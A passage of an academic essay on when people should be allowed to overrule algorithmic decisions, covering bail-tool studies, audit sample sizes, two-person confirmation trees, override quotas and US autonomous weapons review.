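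Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. If only 11 of the 80 defendants the tool rated lowest-risk would have done so, the tool's rate is 13.75%, and the judge's choice of whom to release added 3.75 percentage points. If the release rates differed, a lenient judge might look unskilled because she accepts more risk than the tool's designers did. They also corrected for luck, since a judge with few cases can look good or bad by chance.

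### How the judges compared with the tool

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been if the tool had chosen whom to release at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. With other ways of estimating the tool's misconduct rate, the share who did worse ranged from 87% to 98%.

Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance, meaning that they could have had less misconduct by releasing the same number of defendants at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 40% to nearly all the judges, and it falls to 41% without the adjustment for differences between shifts. The published article says only that most judges' override decisions were no better than random.

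Stricter judges did not have reliably lower misconduct rates among the people they released. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants and would have been an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Detention still prevented some misconduct, because releasing everyone would have freed about 6,500 more people and raised misconduct cases over the whole period from about 5,000 to 5,600.

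These results come from one city and one tool. Ashesh Rambachan estimated from other data that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges. His figure is a minimum and comes from a different test, so it does not contradict the 90%, but neither figure applies to judges in general.

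### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The stronger group contained every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the tool was below 90%. This standard is generous, so some of these judges probably were worse than the tool. On average, the stronger group reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the tool, while the weaker group increased it by 3.5 points.

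Angelova and colleagues found no reliable link between judges' performance and their years of experience, sex, race, party registration, law degree, past work as a prosecutor or how often they overrode the tool. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this may be a coincidence. If none of the eight characteristics tested mattered, there would still be roughly a one in three chance that at least one would look significant.

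The two groups also used the facts behind the risk score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. Among otherwise similar defendants, an out-of-state address made weaker judges 9 percentage points less likely to release someone, compared with 3 points for stronger judges, although an address predicts little about misconduct. Weaker judges also set money bail more often, while stronger judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones put more on race.

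Some of the stronger judges' success may come from ordering treatment rather than from better predictions. If treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at choosing whom to release. A court could then get the same benefit by following the tool and offering treatment more widely.

Angelova and colleagues also examined what judges did after hearing a case in which a defendant already on pretrial release was charged with homicide or another serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points, even though such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant and a different judge had usually released the accused. Rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. The drop was concentrated among the weaker judges, though the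 difference between them and the other judges narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

This is rare evidence of how overseers decide, which is the subject of the competence principle. Someone who stays in jail because a stranger has just committed a murder has much the same complaint as the defendant before Brennan's irrational jury. If the jailed person's race contributed to the decision, the case also resembles the Muslim defendant's before the morally unreasonable jury. But these patterns appear only in averages, so we can't tell from them which defendants the judges wronged.

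### A right only to release

A court could let judges release people whom the tool would detain, but not detain people whom it would release. The judge could then only veto the use of force, like the officer who can only block an arrest. At first glance, this fits the competence principle better than a general power to override.

The data give some support to this design. Of the 3,142 defendants released against the tool's advice, 29% committed misconduct, about twice the rate among those released on its advice. If an override to release is right whenever the defendant commits no misconduct, the precision of these overrides was 71%. By the break-even rule, they do more good than harm unless a case of misconduct is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless detention.

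This figure mostly shows that the tool recommends detaining many people who would cause no trouble. It does not show that the judges chose well. They might have done equally well by releasing high-risk defendants at random, since nobody knows how the 2,721 who stayed in jail would have behaved.

The 3,784 people detained against the tool's advice have no outcomes to count, but the averages allow a rough estimate. If 13.8% of all 31,992 defendants whom the tool recommended releasing would have committed misconduct, that is about 4,415 cases. Those who went free account for about 4,070, which leaves about 350 among the detained defendants, or 9% of them. Given the margin of error, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 22%. Even at 22%, the judges detained more than three people needlessly for each one who would have committed misconduct. On this estimate, letting judges override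 the tool only to release people would remove the less accurate kind of override.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the tool choose whom to release, at the judges' existing release rates, would save about $2.8 million a year by preventing misconduct. They estimate that releasing everyone would address a greater cost, restoring about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits, before subtracting the harm from additional offences.

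However, the study's categories do not exactly match a release-only right. A defendant counts as released if he left jail at any time before trial, even if he had to pay. Of those released against the tool's advice, 82% had money bail, and some judges may have expected the defendant to be unable to pay it. Other defendants count as detained because they could not pay their bail. A release-only right would therefore have to prohibit unaffordable bail as well as outright detention. The data also cannot show how judges would behave under the new rule. They might free fewer high-risk defendants if they could no longer detain low-risk ones, and a legislature worried about crime might make the tool recommend detention more often.

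A release can also harm people who had no say in it. About 900 of the 3,142 defendants committed misconduct, and most of them were arrested for a new offence. If a released defendant assaults someone, the victim can complain that the judge exposed him to undue risk, even though she used no force against him. A judge may also know about a danger that the tool ignores, such as a threat against a witness, and a strict release-only right would stop her from acting on it.

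Harsh overrides look better in parole than in bail. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers in Georgia, who could supervise people more or less closely than a risk score recommended. It examined 8,352 cases near the score's cutoffs and compared officers who had been randomly assigned their parolees. When officers chose closer supervision, fewer parolees were arrested again within three years, while looser supervision had no significant effect. Close supervision may prevent crime whoever receives it, so the result does not show that the officers picked the right people. Close supervision is also a much smaller burden on a parolee than jail is on a defendant, so the case for banning harsh overrides is strongest when they send someone to jail.

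### How many overrides an audit needs

Angelova and colleagues could measure the court as a whole, but they say that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to be reliable. Anyone who audits individuals will face this problem. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish a judge whose override precision is 60% from one at the break-even point of 50%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of overrides to check is

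*n* = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. In the bail study, the average judge made about 112 overrides in 41 months. An auditor can see the outcomes of only the roughly 51 that were releases, so at that pace an audit would take years.

| Judge's true precision | Overrides needed | Years if the auditor can check every override | Years if the auditor can check only releases |
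|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | 24 | 53 |
| 60% | 194 | 6 | 13 |
| 70% | 47 | 1.4 | 3 |

Individual judges are harder to audit when the outcome is rare. If 5% of released defendants normally commit a violent crime, an auditor needs about 670 releases to detect a judge whose rate is 7.5%, but the average judge in the study had about 500. Soldiers supervising missiles can't be audited individually, because all the Patriot batteries in Iraq together engaged only 11 targets.

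Judges' skill seems to persist. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's performance in the first and second halves of her cases and found a correlation of 0.64 after removing the effect of chance. But an auditor has to work with records that include chance, and in those records, first-half performance explained only 8% of the variation in second-half performance.

### Audits in hiring, child welfare and another court

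Employers face a similar problem, because they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An earlier version of the paper found that the test increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires, whereas in the bail court frequent overriding did not predict performance. Because the hiring study compared managers, it does not show that any particular override was a mistake.

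A software fault allowed a more direct audit at the child-welfare hotline whose staff followed a risk tool less often when its score was wrong. The fault made the tool display incorrect scores, and Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) could identify the affected calls, so they did not have to guess what would have happened to each child. Other institutions could check overrides the same way after discovering a data error, though this tests only whether people notice faulty scores, not whether they can improve on correct ones.

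A newer court study seems to contradict the bail results. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in 1,891 cases. Without seeing it, the judge disagreed with the tool in 30% of cases, mostly by being more lenient. Seeing it reduced disagreement to about 25% but did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have committed no misconduct if released without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though AI models have improved greatly since.

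Angelova and colleagues compare the judge and the tool at the same release rate, so they test only which is better at choosing whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the decisions without equalizing release rates, so the tool's severity counts against it. Among defendants whose judge did not see the tool's advice, the tool recommended cash bail for 36%, while the judge imposed it on 25%. A tool can therefore be good at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues also show that the judge does better than the tool when needless bail is given enough weight relative to misconduct, so the result of an audit can favor either one depending on how it weighs these errors.

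The Wisconsin trial involved only one judge, as Raji and Liu (2025) note in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, and that judge may simply have been a good one. They also argue that a trial's design can change how readily people follow a tool. The judge saw the recommendation only in even-numbered cases, and might have relied on it more if it had appeared in every case.

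### What an audit rewards

An audit can penalise an overseer for pursuing a legitimate goal that the audit does not measure. A sentencing judge may consider punishment, deterrence and mercy as well as the risk of another crime, so an audit based only on rearrests could make mercy look like poor judgement. Bail law is narrow enough to mostly avoid this problem. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the weaker judges were sacrificing accuracy for some other aim. When they weighted offences by their cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. The stronger judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so concern for racial fairness does not explain the weaker judges' results.

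Judges may also stop overriding the tool because they want to protect their records. The economist Alex Albright (2025) studied bail decisions, some made with a recommendation and some without. In marginal cases, recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a mistake when they followed a recommendation. An audit that checks only overrides would strengthen this incentive, because mistakes they made by following the tool would never appear on their records.

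Auditors can reduce the problem by also checking cases in which the judge followed the tool, and by giving her credit for catching the tool's errors. The comparison at equal release rates covers all of a judge's decisions, but a judge who copies the tool's ranking will score the same as the tool, and so better than 90% of her colleagues. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, propose an algorithm that sometimes withholds its recommendation. In those cases, a judge has to decide for herself and cannot justify her decision by pointing to a default.

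### Withdrawing the power to override

An institution could treat the power to override as a licence and withdraw it from people whose overrides do harm. This fits the part of the competence principle about who may decide. Suppose that six of 62 judges have a precision of 60% and the rest 50%, and that the court lets judges keep the power only if they prove themselves over 194 checked overrides. About five of the six good judges would pass, along with one or two of the others. If the court instead let all judges keep the power until an audit proved them harmful, nearly all 62 would keep it.

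Licensing only the stronger judges to override the tool might reduce misconduct little more than abolishing overrides would. If every judge in the bail study had kept her release rate but let the tool choose whom to release, misconduct would have fallen by 2.4 percentage points. Letting the stronger judges continue to override would have cut it by only about 0.3 points more, because they decided 21% of the cases. Even that estimate is optimistic, because these judges were evaluated on the same cases used to classify them as stronger. The gain could shrink further as tools improve. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the points system with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the tool rose from 90% to 95%.

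Auditing the reasons for overrides would be faster than auditing judges. If judges recorded their reasons, and one reason accounted for a tenth of their overrides to release defendants, the court would have more than 300 examples within 41 months, enough to distinguish 60% precision from 50%. The court could then forbid reasons, such as an out-of-state address, that lead to bad decisions, and add useful facts to the tool, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. This would also protect individual defendants better than a licence does, because a judge with a good overall record can still jail someone for a bad reason.

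## Quotas and second opinions: limiting who may overrule and how often

Auditing one judge's overrides can take years, during which she keeps overruling the AI. An institution can instead limit overrides before it knows how good anyone is at them. It can require two people to agree before rejecting the AI's answer, or give each official a fixed number of overrides. The evidence on both limits is indirect. Researchers have tested the two-person rule by recombining judgements people had already made, and the quota with a mathematical model and old records from a homelessness service.

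### A second person breaks the tie

Andersen, Analytis and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation trees*, proposed a simple procedure for yes-or-no decisions, now called the hybrid confirmation tree.

1. A person and an AI system judge the same case without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and her answer is final.

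Overruling the AI takes two people who both reach the opposite answer, and the AI's answer stands only if at least one person agrees with it.

Both people in the tree judge the case itself, so they need to be good at the task. They do not need to be able to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, the skill that officials lack according to the competence objection.

### The tree compared with AI advice

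*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. It used ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. In four of them, doctors judged skin lesions or growths found during colonoscopies. In the others, people judged deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and the risk that an offender would be arrested again. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI advice, added the AI's answer and worked out what the tree would have decided.

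The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a margin of error from about 3.7 to 5.3. In four datasets, the margin of error includes zero. In the medical datasets, the gains were 3.3 and 4.7 points for skin lesions, 2.2 points for experienced colonoscopists and 1.1 points for less experienced ones. The tree also required extra work, because it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

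When correct AI advice contradicted people's own judgement, those who saw the advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the tree's second person sided with the correct AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the tree's second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tree gained overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

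These averages allow a rough estimate of override precision. Correct AI answers contradicted the first person in 21% of cases, and wrong ones in 13%.

| Per 100 cases | One person who sees the AI's advice | Confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of a wrong answer | 10 | 6 |
| Overrides of a right answer | 14 | 6 |
| Override precision | 43% | 50% |

The second opinion prevents more than half of the mistaken overrides, but also about four in ten of the correct ones. An institution that keeps people in the process mainly to catch the AI's errors would catch fewer of them with the tree. This could leave the institution worse off if those errors do much more harm than needless overrides.

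The tree does badly when people are poor at the task. In the dataset of hotel reviews, people working alone detected fakes 51% of the time, close to chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy did about 6 points better than the tree. People needed to defer to the AI more, and a second opinion from someone who was guessing added nothing.

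The choice of second person matters too. Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. When the second person came from the weakest group, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse than AI advice. It did 6 to 17 points better when that person came from the strongest group, and the weakest first judges gained most. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors judge every case and reserve its best diagnosticians for disagreements. It would first have to identify those diagnosticians. That is easier when a biopsy later gives the right answer than in a bail court, where auditors struggle to measure individual judges' skill.

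### Whether the tree beats the AI alone

Beating AI advice does not answer the competence objection, which compares people's decisions with those of the AI alone.

Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and each person in 80%, and that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another. For 1,000 cases, the tree works as follows.

| First person | AI | Cases | Right after any tie-break |
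|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 720 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 144 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 928 |

The tree is right in 92.8% of cases, more often than the AI, although each person is less accurate than the AI. Two people overrule the AI together in 100 cases and are right in 64 of them. So two people can competently overrule an AI that is more accurate than either of them, because their agreement is evidence that the AI is wrong.

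In general, let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* each person's. Two people correct the AI when both are right and it is wrong, which has probability *h*²(1 − *a*). They spoil a right answer with probability (1 − *h*)²*a*. The tree therefore beats the AI when

[*h*/(1 − *h*)]² > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The square of a person's odds of being right must exceed the AI's odds. In the example, people's odds are four to one and the AI's are nine to one, so the condition holds (16 is greater than 9). If the AI improves to 99% accuracy, its odds become 99 to one, and each person must be right about 91% of the time for the tree to keep its advantage.

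Shared errors can eliminate this advantage. Suppose the two people have had the same training, and in half of all cases the second reaches whatever answer the first did. Or suppose their errors are independent of each other, but the first person makes every mistake the AI makes, perhaps because the same feature of an image misleads both that person and the AI.

| | Tree's accuracy | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Of which correct |
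|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 92.8% | 100 | 64 |
| Second person matches the first in half of cases | 86.4% | 180 | 72 |
| First person makes every mistake the AI makes | 88.0% | 20 | 0 |

Both kinds of shared error lower the tree's accuracy below the AI's 90%. The tree loses its advantage if the second person automatically reaches the first person's answer in more than about 22% of cases. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003 may have had a similar problem.

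Real people's errors overlap. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tested the tree on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and political forecasts. In five of the six, people agreed with one another more than with the AI, even after correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2 to 10 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people.

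*Beyond AI advice* reports more mixed results. The tree narrowed the gap where people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, and increased their lead where they did better. In some of these datasets, though, the AI was weak. An early version of ChatGPT judged only 52% of the news headlines correctly, and people judging book reviews were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI. Most of the other systems were image classifiers or simple statistical models. Current AI would often be harder to beat, so these datasets probably make the tree look better than it would with current AI.

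On this evidence, the tree lessens the harm of letting people overrule a better AI but usually does not remove it. An institution can improve its chances by choosing two people with different training and keeping each from seeing the other's answer or the AI's. This may become harder if both consult similar chatbots while they work. Berger and colleagues mention the concern that language models make people's knowledge more alike.

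An institution can also use the tree to make one kind of override harder than the other. Many AI systems give a probability, and the institution chooses how high it must be to count as a yes. If a hospital sets that threshold low, the AI will flag more lesions as cancerous, and it will take two doctors to dismiss each flag. At the extreme, the AI flags every lesion, and a single doctor's suspicion is enough for a diagnosis of cancer. A low threshold suits decisions in which a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, as in the break-even rule for vetoes.

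### A fixed budget of overrides

A quota limits how often an official may overrule the AI but lets her choose when. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out when she should use her overrides. In their model, a caseworker makes one decision in each of *T* periods and has *K* overrides. The standard rule gives a scarce resource, such as a place in supported housing, to the neediest household. Sometimes a less needy household would benefit more, and the caseworker can use an override to give it the place. She knows how much an override would gain in the current case, but not in later ones.

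The best policy is a threshold rule. She should override only if the gain now is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. If *V*(*t*, *k*) is the total gain she can expect with *t* periods and *k* overrides left, the threshold is

*V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1).

Suppose she has two cases and one override. In half of all cases an override would gain nothing, and in the rest the gain is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. If she saves the override, she can expect to gain half of 5, or 2.5, from the second case. She should therefore use it on the first case only if it would gain at least 2.5, which happens 37.5% of the time.

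| How she uses her overrides | Average total gain |
|---|---|
| One override, at the first chance of any gain | 3.75 |
| One override, following the threshold rule | 3.91 |
| One override, knowing both cases in advance | 4.17 |
| No limit on overrides | 5.00 |

With three cases, the threshold starts at 3.91, which is the value of still having the one override with two cases left. It falls to 2.5 for the second case, and any gain is enough for the last.

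Rare large gains make saving an override more attractive. Suppose again that half the cases offer no gain, but now nine in ten of the rest offer a gain of 1 and one in ten offers a gain of 41. The average is unchanged, so the threshold is still 2.5. Only a gain of 41 exceeds it, so the caseworker uses her override on the first case just 5% of the time. Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 20 periods with five overrides. The best policy was to save most overrides for the final periods when a few gains were very large, and to spread them almost evenly when gains were more alike.

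They also proved that increasing every gain in proportion does not change how often the caseworker overrides. If every gain doubles, the threshold doubles too. An institution therefore cannot infer from frequent overrides that much is at stake in each one.

However, the model doesn't support imposing a quota on people who decide well. Its caseworker never overrides wrongly, so limiting her to one override reduces the average gain from 5 to 3.91. A quota makes sense only if overrides use up something scarce, such as housing, or if many of them are mistakes.

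A quota also fits poorly with Brennan's insistence that each decision be competent. Suppose an override would gain 2 for either of two families. The caseworker saves her override when the first family comes and uses it for the second. The first family can complain that the outcome depended on its place in the queue. Once an official has used up her quota, she has to enforce the AI's decision even if she has clear proof that it is wrong. An institution could avoid the worst of these cases by exempting from the quota errors that anyone can check, such as a mistaken identity.

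### What caseworkers in St. Louis did

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and gives more support. They used their own judgement, with no AI, scoring system or formal quota on overrides. The researchers trained a small decision tree to predict these placements from 34 facts about each household, such as age, income and disability. They treated its predictions as the caseworkers' usual routine and counted every departure as an override. By this measure, caseworkers overrode the routine in about 21% of placements, though some of these may be the tree's errors.

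Caseworkers' overrides varied with the supply of places. When the number of households leaving transitional housing in the previous week was one standard deviation (4.4 households) higher than usual, the odds that a caseworker would send someone to a shelter instead of the predicted transitional housing were 19% lower. Those odds were 16% higher when 5.7 more households than usual had left emergency shelters. The odds of the opposite override, from shelter to transitional housing, were 16% lower after more departures from shelters and 10% higher after more departures from transitional housing, though the last result was not quite statistically significant.

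This fits a model in which overriding becomes easier when places are free, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that it fits equally well with the simpler idea that people fill empty beds. On a longer-run measure, caseworkers moved people into transitional housing less often when it had more spare places than usual for that point in the fiscal year, the opposite of what the model predicts. This may be because earlier overrides had used up places, and the association disappears when the measure counts only departures.

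The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in November, December or June. Someone with a fixed number of overrides might use them early if they all brought fairly similar gains. Or households that had waited over the weekend may have had more unusual needs on Monday. These descriptive data cannot settle which explanation is right or show how officials would behave under a quota on overruling an AI.

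### Whether people know what an override will gain

The model mainly assumes that people correctly judge how much each override would gain. The St. Louis records offer some evidence that caseworkers did this when they moved households up to transitional housing, but not when they moved households down to shelters. The households moved up had a larger estimated gain from the change than nearly all of 1,000 random groups of similar size, while the households moved down had gains no different from those of random groups. These gains are statistical estimates, because nobody observed how each household would have fared in the other placement.

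Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for similar skill among college advisers at Georgia State University. An algorithm flagged students at risk, and five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and recorded what they did, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting a talk with an instructor. The researchers asked whether these actions were related to later grades and continued enrollment among students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. If so, the advisers may have been using information an algorithm lacked.

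Five kinds of action passed this test, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of all the advisers' actions were plausibly expert in this sense. The advisers' notes support this, because they mention personal circumstances, money problems and career goals. Expertly targeted actions must pass the test, but other actions can pass it too. An action can be related to later grades because it changed them, even if the adviser chose the student at random. The researchers show that records alone can never prove that an action was expertly targeted. The advisers were also adding help rather than overruling a recommendation, so their skill may not carry over to overrides.

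Other findings are less encouraging for quotas. Schechtman and colleagues cite research by Balakrishnan and others in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. In *Beyond AI advice*, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% when it was wrong, so they were only weakly able to tell good advice from bad. If Himmelreich is right that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, a quota is even riskier.

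The overseer in the earlier example has an AI that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. She wants to override 100 of the 1,000, but is right about only 30 of those. Suppose a quota limits her to 20 overrides and she uses them where she feels surest.

| | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| No quota | 30 | 70 | 86.0% |
| Quota of 20, confidence is a good guide (60% right) | 12 | 8 | 90.4% |
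| Quota of 20, confidence tells her nothing (30% right) | 6 | 14 | 89.2% |
| Quota of 20, confidence misleads her (10% right) | 2 | 18 | 88.4% |

The quota raises accuracy in every case compared with free overriding, because there are fewer overrides. But it improves on the AI alone only if her confidence is a good guide to when she is right. An institution could test this before setting a quota by asking officials to rate their confidence in each proposed override and comparing the ratings with what turned out to be true. If confidence proves uninformative, a smaller quota is always better, down to zero.

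Pokharel and colleagues suggest that an official who is unsure of the gain could still use a threshold, but apply it to the gain she should expect given what she sees. For instance, if cases that appear to offer a gain of 4 offer 2 on average, she should save her override in the two-case example. This requires her to know how unreliable her impressions are, which overconfident people do not.

### Limiting the size of an adjustment

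When an AI's answer is a number, an institution can limit how far people may change it. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who had shown in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In experiments published in 2018, they let participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical model. More participants chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustment mattered little. They apparently wanted some control but did not need much. Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts also made better forecasts, because more of them used the model.

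In Sele and Chugunova's later experiment, letting people adjust the model's recommendations made them more willing to use them, but slightly lowered accuracy. The two results are compatible. A right to adjust helps when people are free to ignore the algorithm, as doctors are, and otherwise would. An institution that can require its officials to use the algorithm doesn't gain this benefit, though the right may make officials more content to use it.

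A small limit on each adjustment also limits the harm a bad one can do. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, unadjusted recommendations were off by 17.4 percentiles on average. If participants could have moved each one by at most 2 percentiles, the average error would have stayed between 15.4 and 19.4, however good their judgment. But the same limit prevents people from fixing the worst mistakes, since a recommendation that is 26 percentiles off would still be at least 24 off. The limit therefore best suits systems whose errors are mostly small, and an institution would need another way to stop the large ones.

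Many coercive decisions leave no room for small adjustments. For example, a judge either detains a defendant or releases him. When a decision is a matter of degree, such as the length of a sentence or the size of a benefit payment, a cap could keep the official's adjustment too small to change anyone's prospects significantly. The competence principle would then hardly apply to her adjustment, though it would still apply to the AI's much larger part of the decision.

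## Weapons review: stopping a system before it is used

Armed forces can stop a system before anyone uses it, while quotas and second opinions limit how people overrule one already in use. Military lawyers review new weapons, and in the United States certain autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials. These reviewers hold a veto-only right, meaning they can refuse a weapon but cannot order a different one. Unlike the Patriot crews in Iraq, they have time, documents and test results. Their rules cover both modern AI and older automation, but armed forces disclose little about individual reviews, so most of the evidence is about the rules rather than how well reviewers apply them.

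### The legal review

The main international rule on weapons review is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. They judge the weapon by its expected use, because soldiers could misuse almost any weapon.

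Each government reviews its own weapons. No international body checks the results, the article does not require anyone to publish them, and only a minority of the protocol's parties have disclosed a regular procedure.

The United States never ratified the protocol but has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton (2026) in *Winning by the Rules*. They distinguish three American processes that people often confuse. The legal review determines whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully. In a separate review, senior officials decide whether an autonomous weapon meets Pentagon policy. Testing establishes what the weapon can do, and both reviews rely on the test results.

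A lawyer can find that no rule bans a weapon without finding that it works well. Commanders might still lawfully use a weapon that mistakes one truck in ten for a tank in a desert where only the enemy drives. Whether that error rate is acceptable is mainly for the senior review to decide.

### The senior review

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for the senior review. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

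An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions must pass twice.

| | Before formal development | Before soldiers receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
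| Failures | The design makes them unlikely and limits the damage | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

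All three officials have to agree, so any one of them can block the weapon. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners supports them. Before development, the officials must also verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do this has to stop or get instructions from an operator.

Four kinds of weapon escape this review:

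- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously;
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle;
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two exemptions for defensive systems cover only those that target equipment, not people. The Patriot in automatic mode, guarding a base against missiles, would probably qualify, so the senior review would not have applied to the weapon whose errors killed three allied airmen in 2003. Ding reports that tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The crew that fired on the Tornado did not know this, but an official with the power to refuse the system could have insisted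 on a correction. Exempt weapons still undergo legal review and testing, and the directive calls for a written record of why each one is exempt.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the military intends. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could already operate with full autonomy, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. Commanders need approval to change how they use such a weapon, but they may not always know when they have changed it. For example, a brigade might send a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

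The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver and does not require officials to do the review later. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waiver and the ambiguity of key terms, and called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

One of those terms is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive requires every weapon to allow but does not define. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how the military uses the weapon. The term can also mislead people. The directive expressly provides for approving weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action, yet a defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has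 always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

### Judging a machine's record instead of its answers

A weapons reviewer only has to judge whether the evidence shows that a weapon is reliable enough. Unlike an operator with a veto, she does not need to tell which of the machine's answers are wrong. She can therefore review it competently even if it is far better than she is at its own task, such as recognising tanks.

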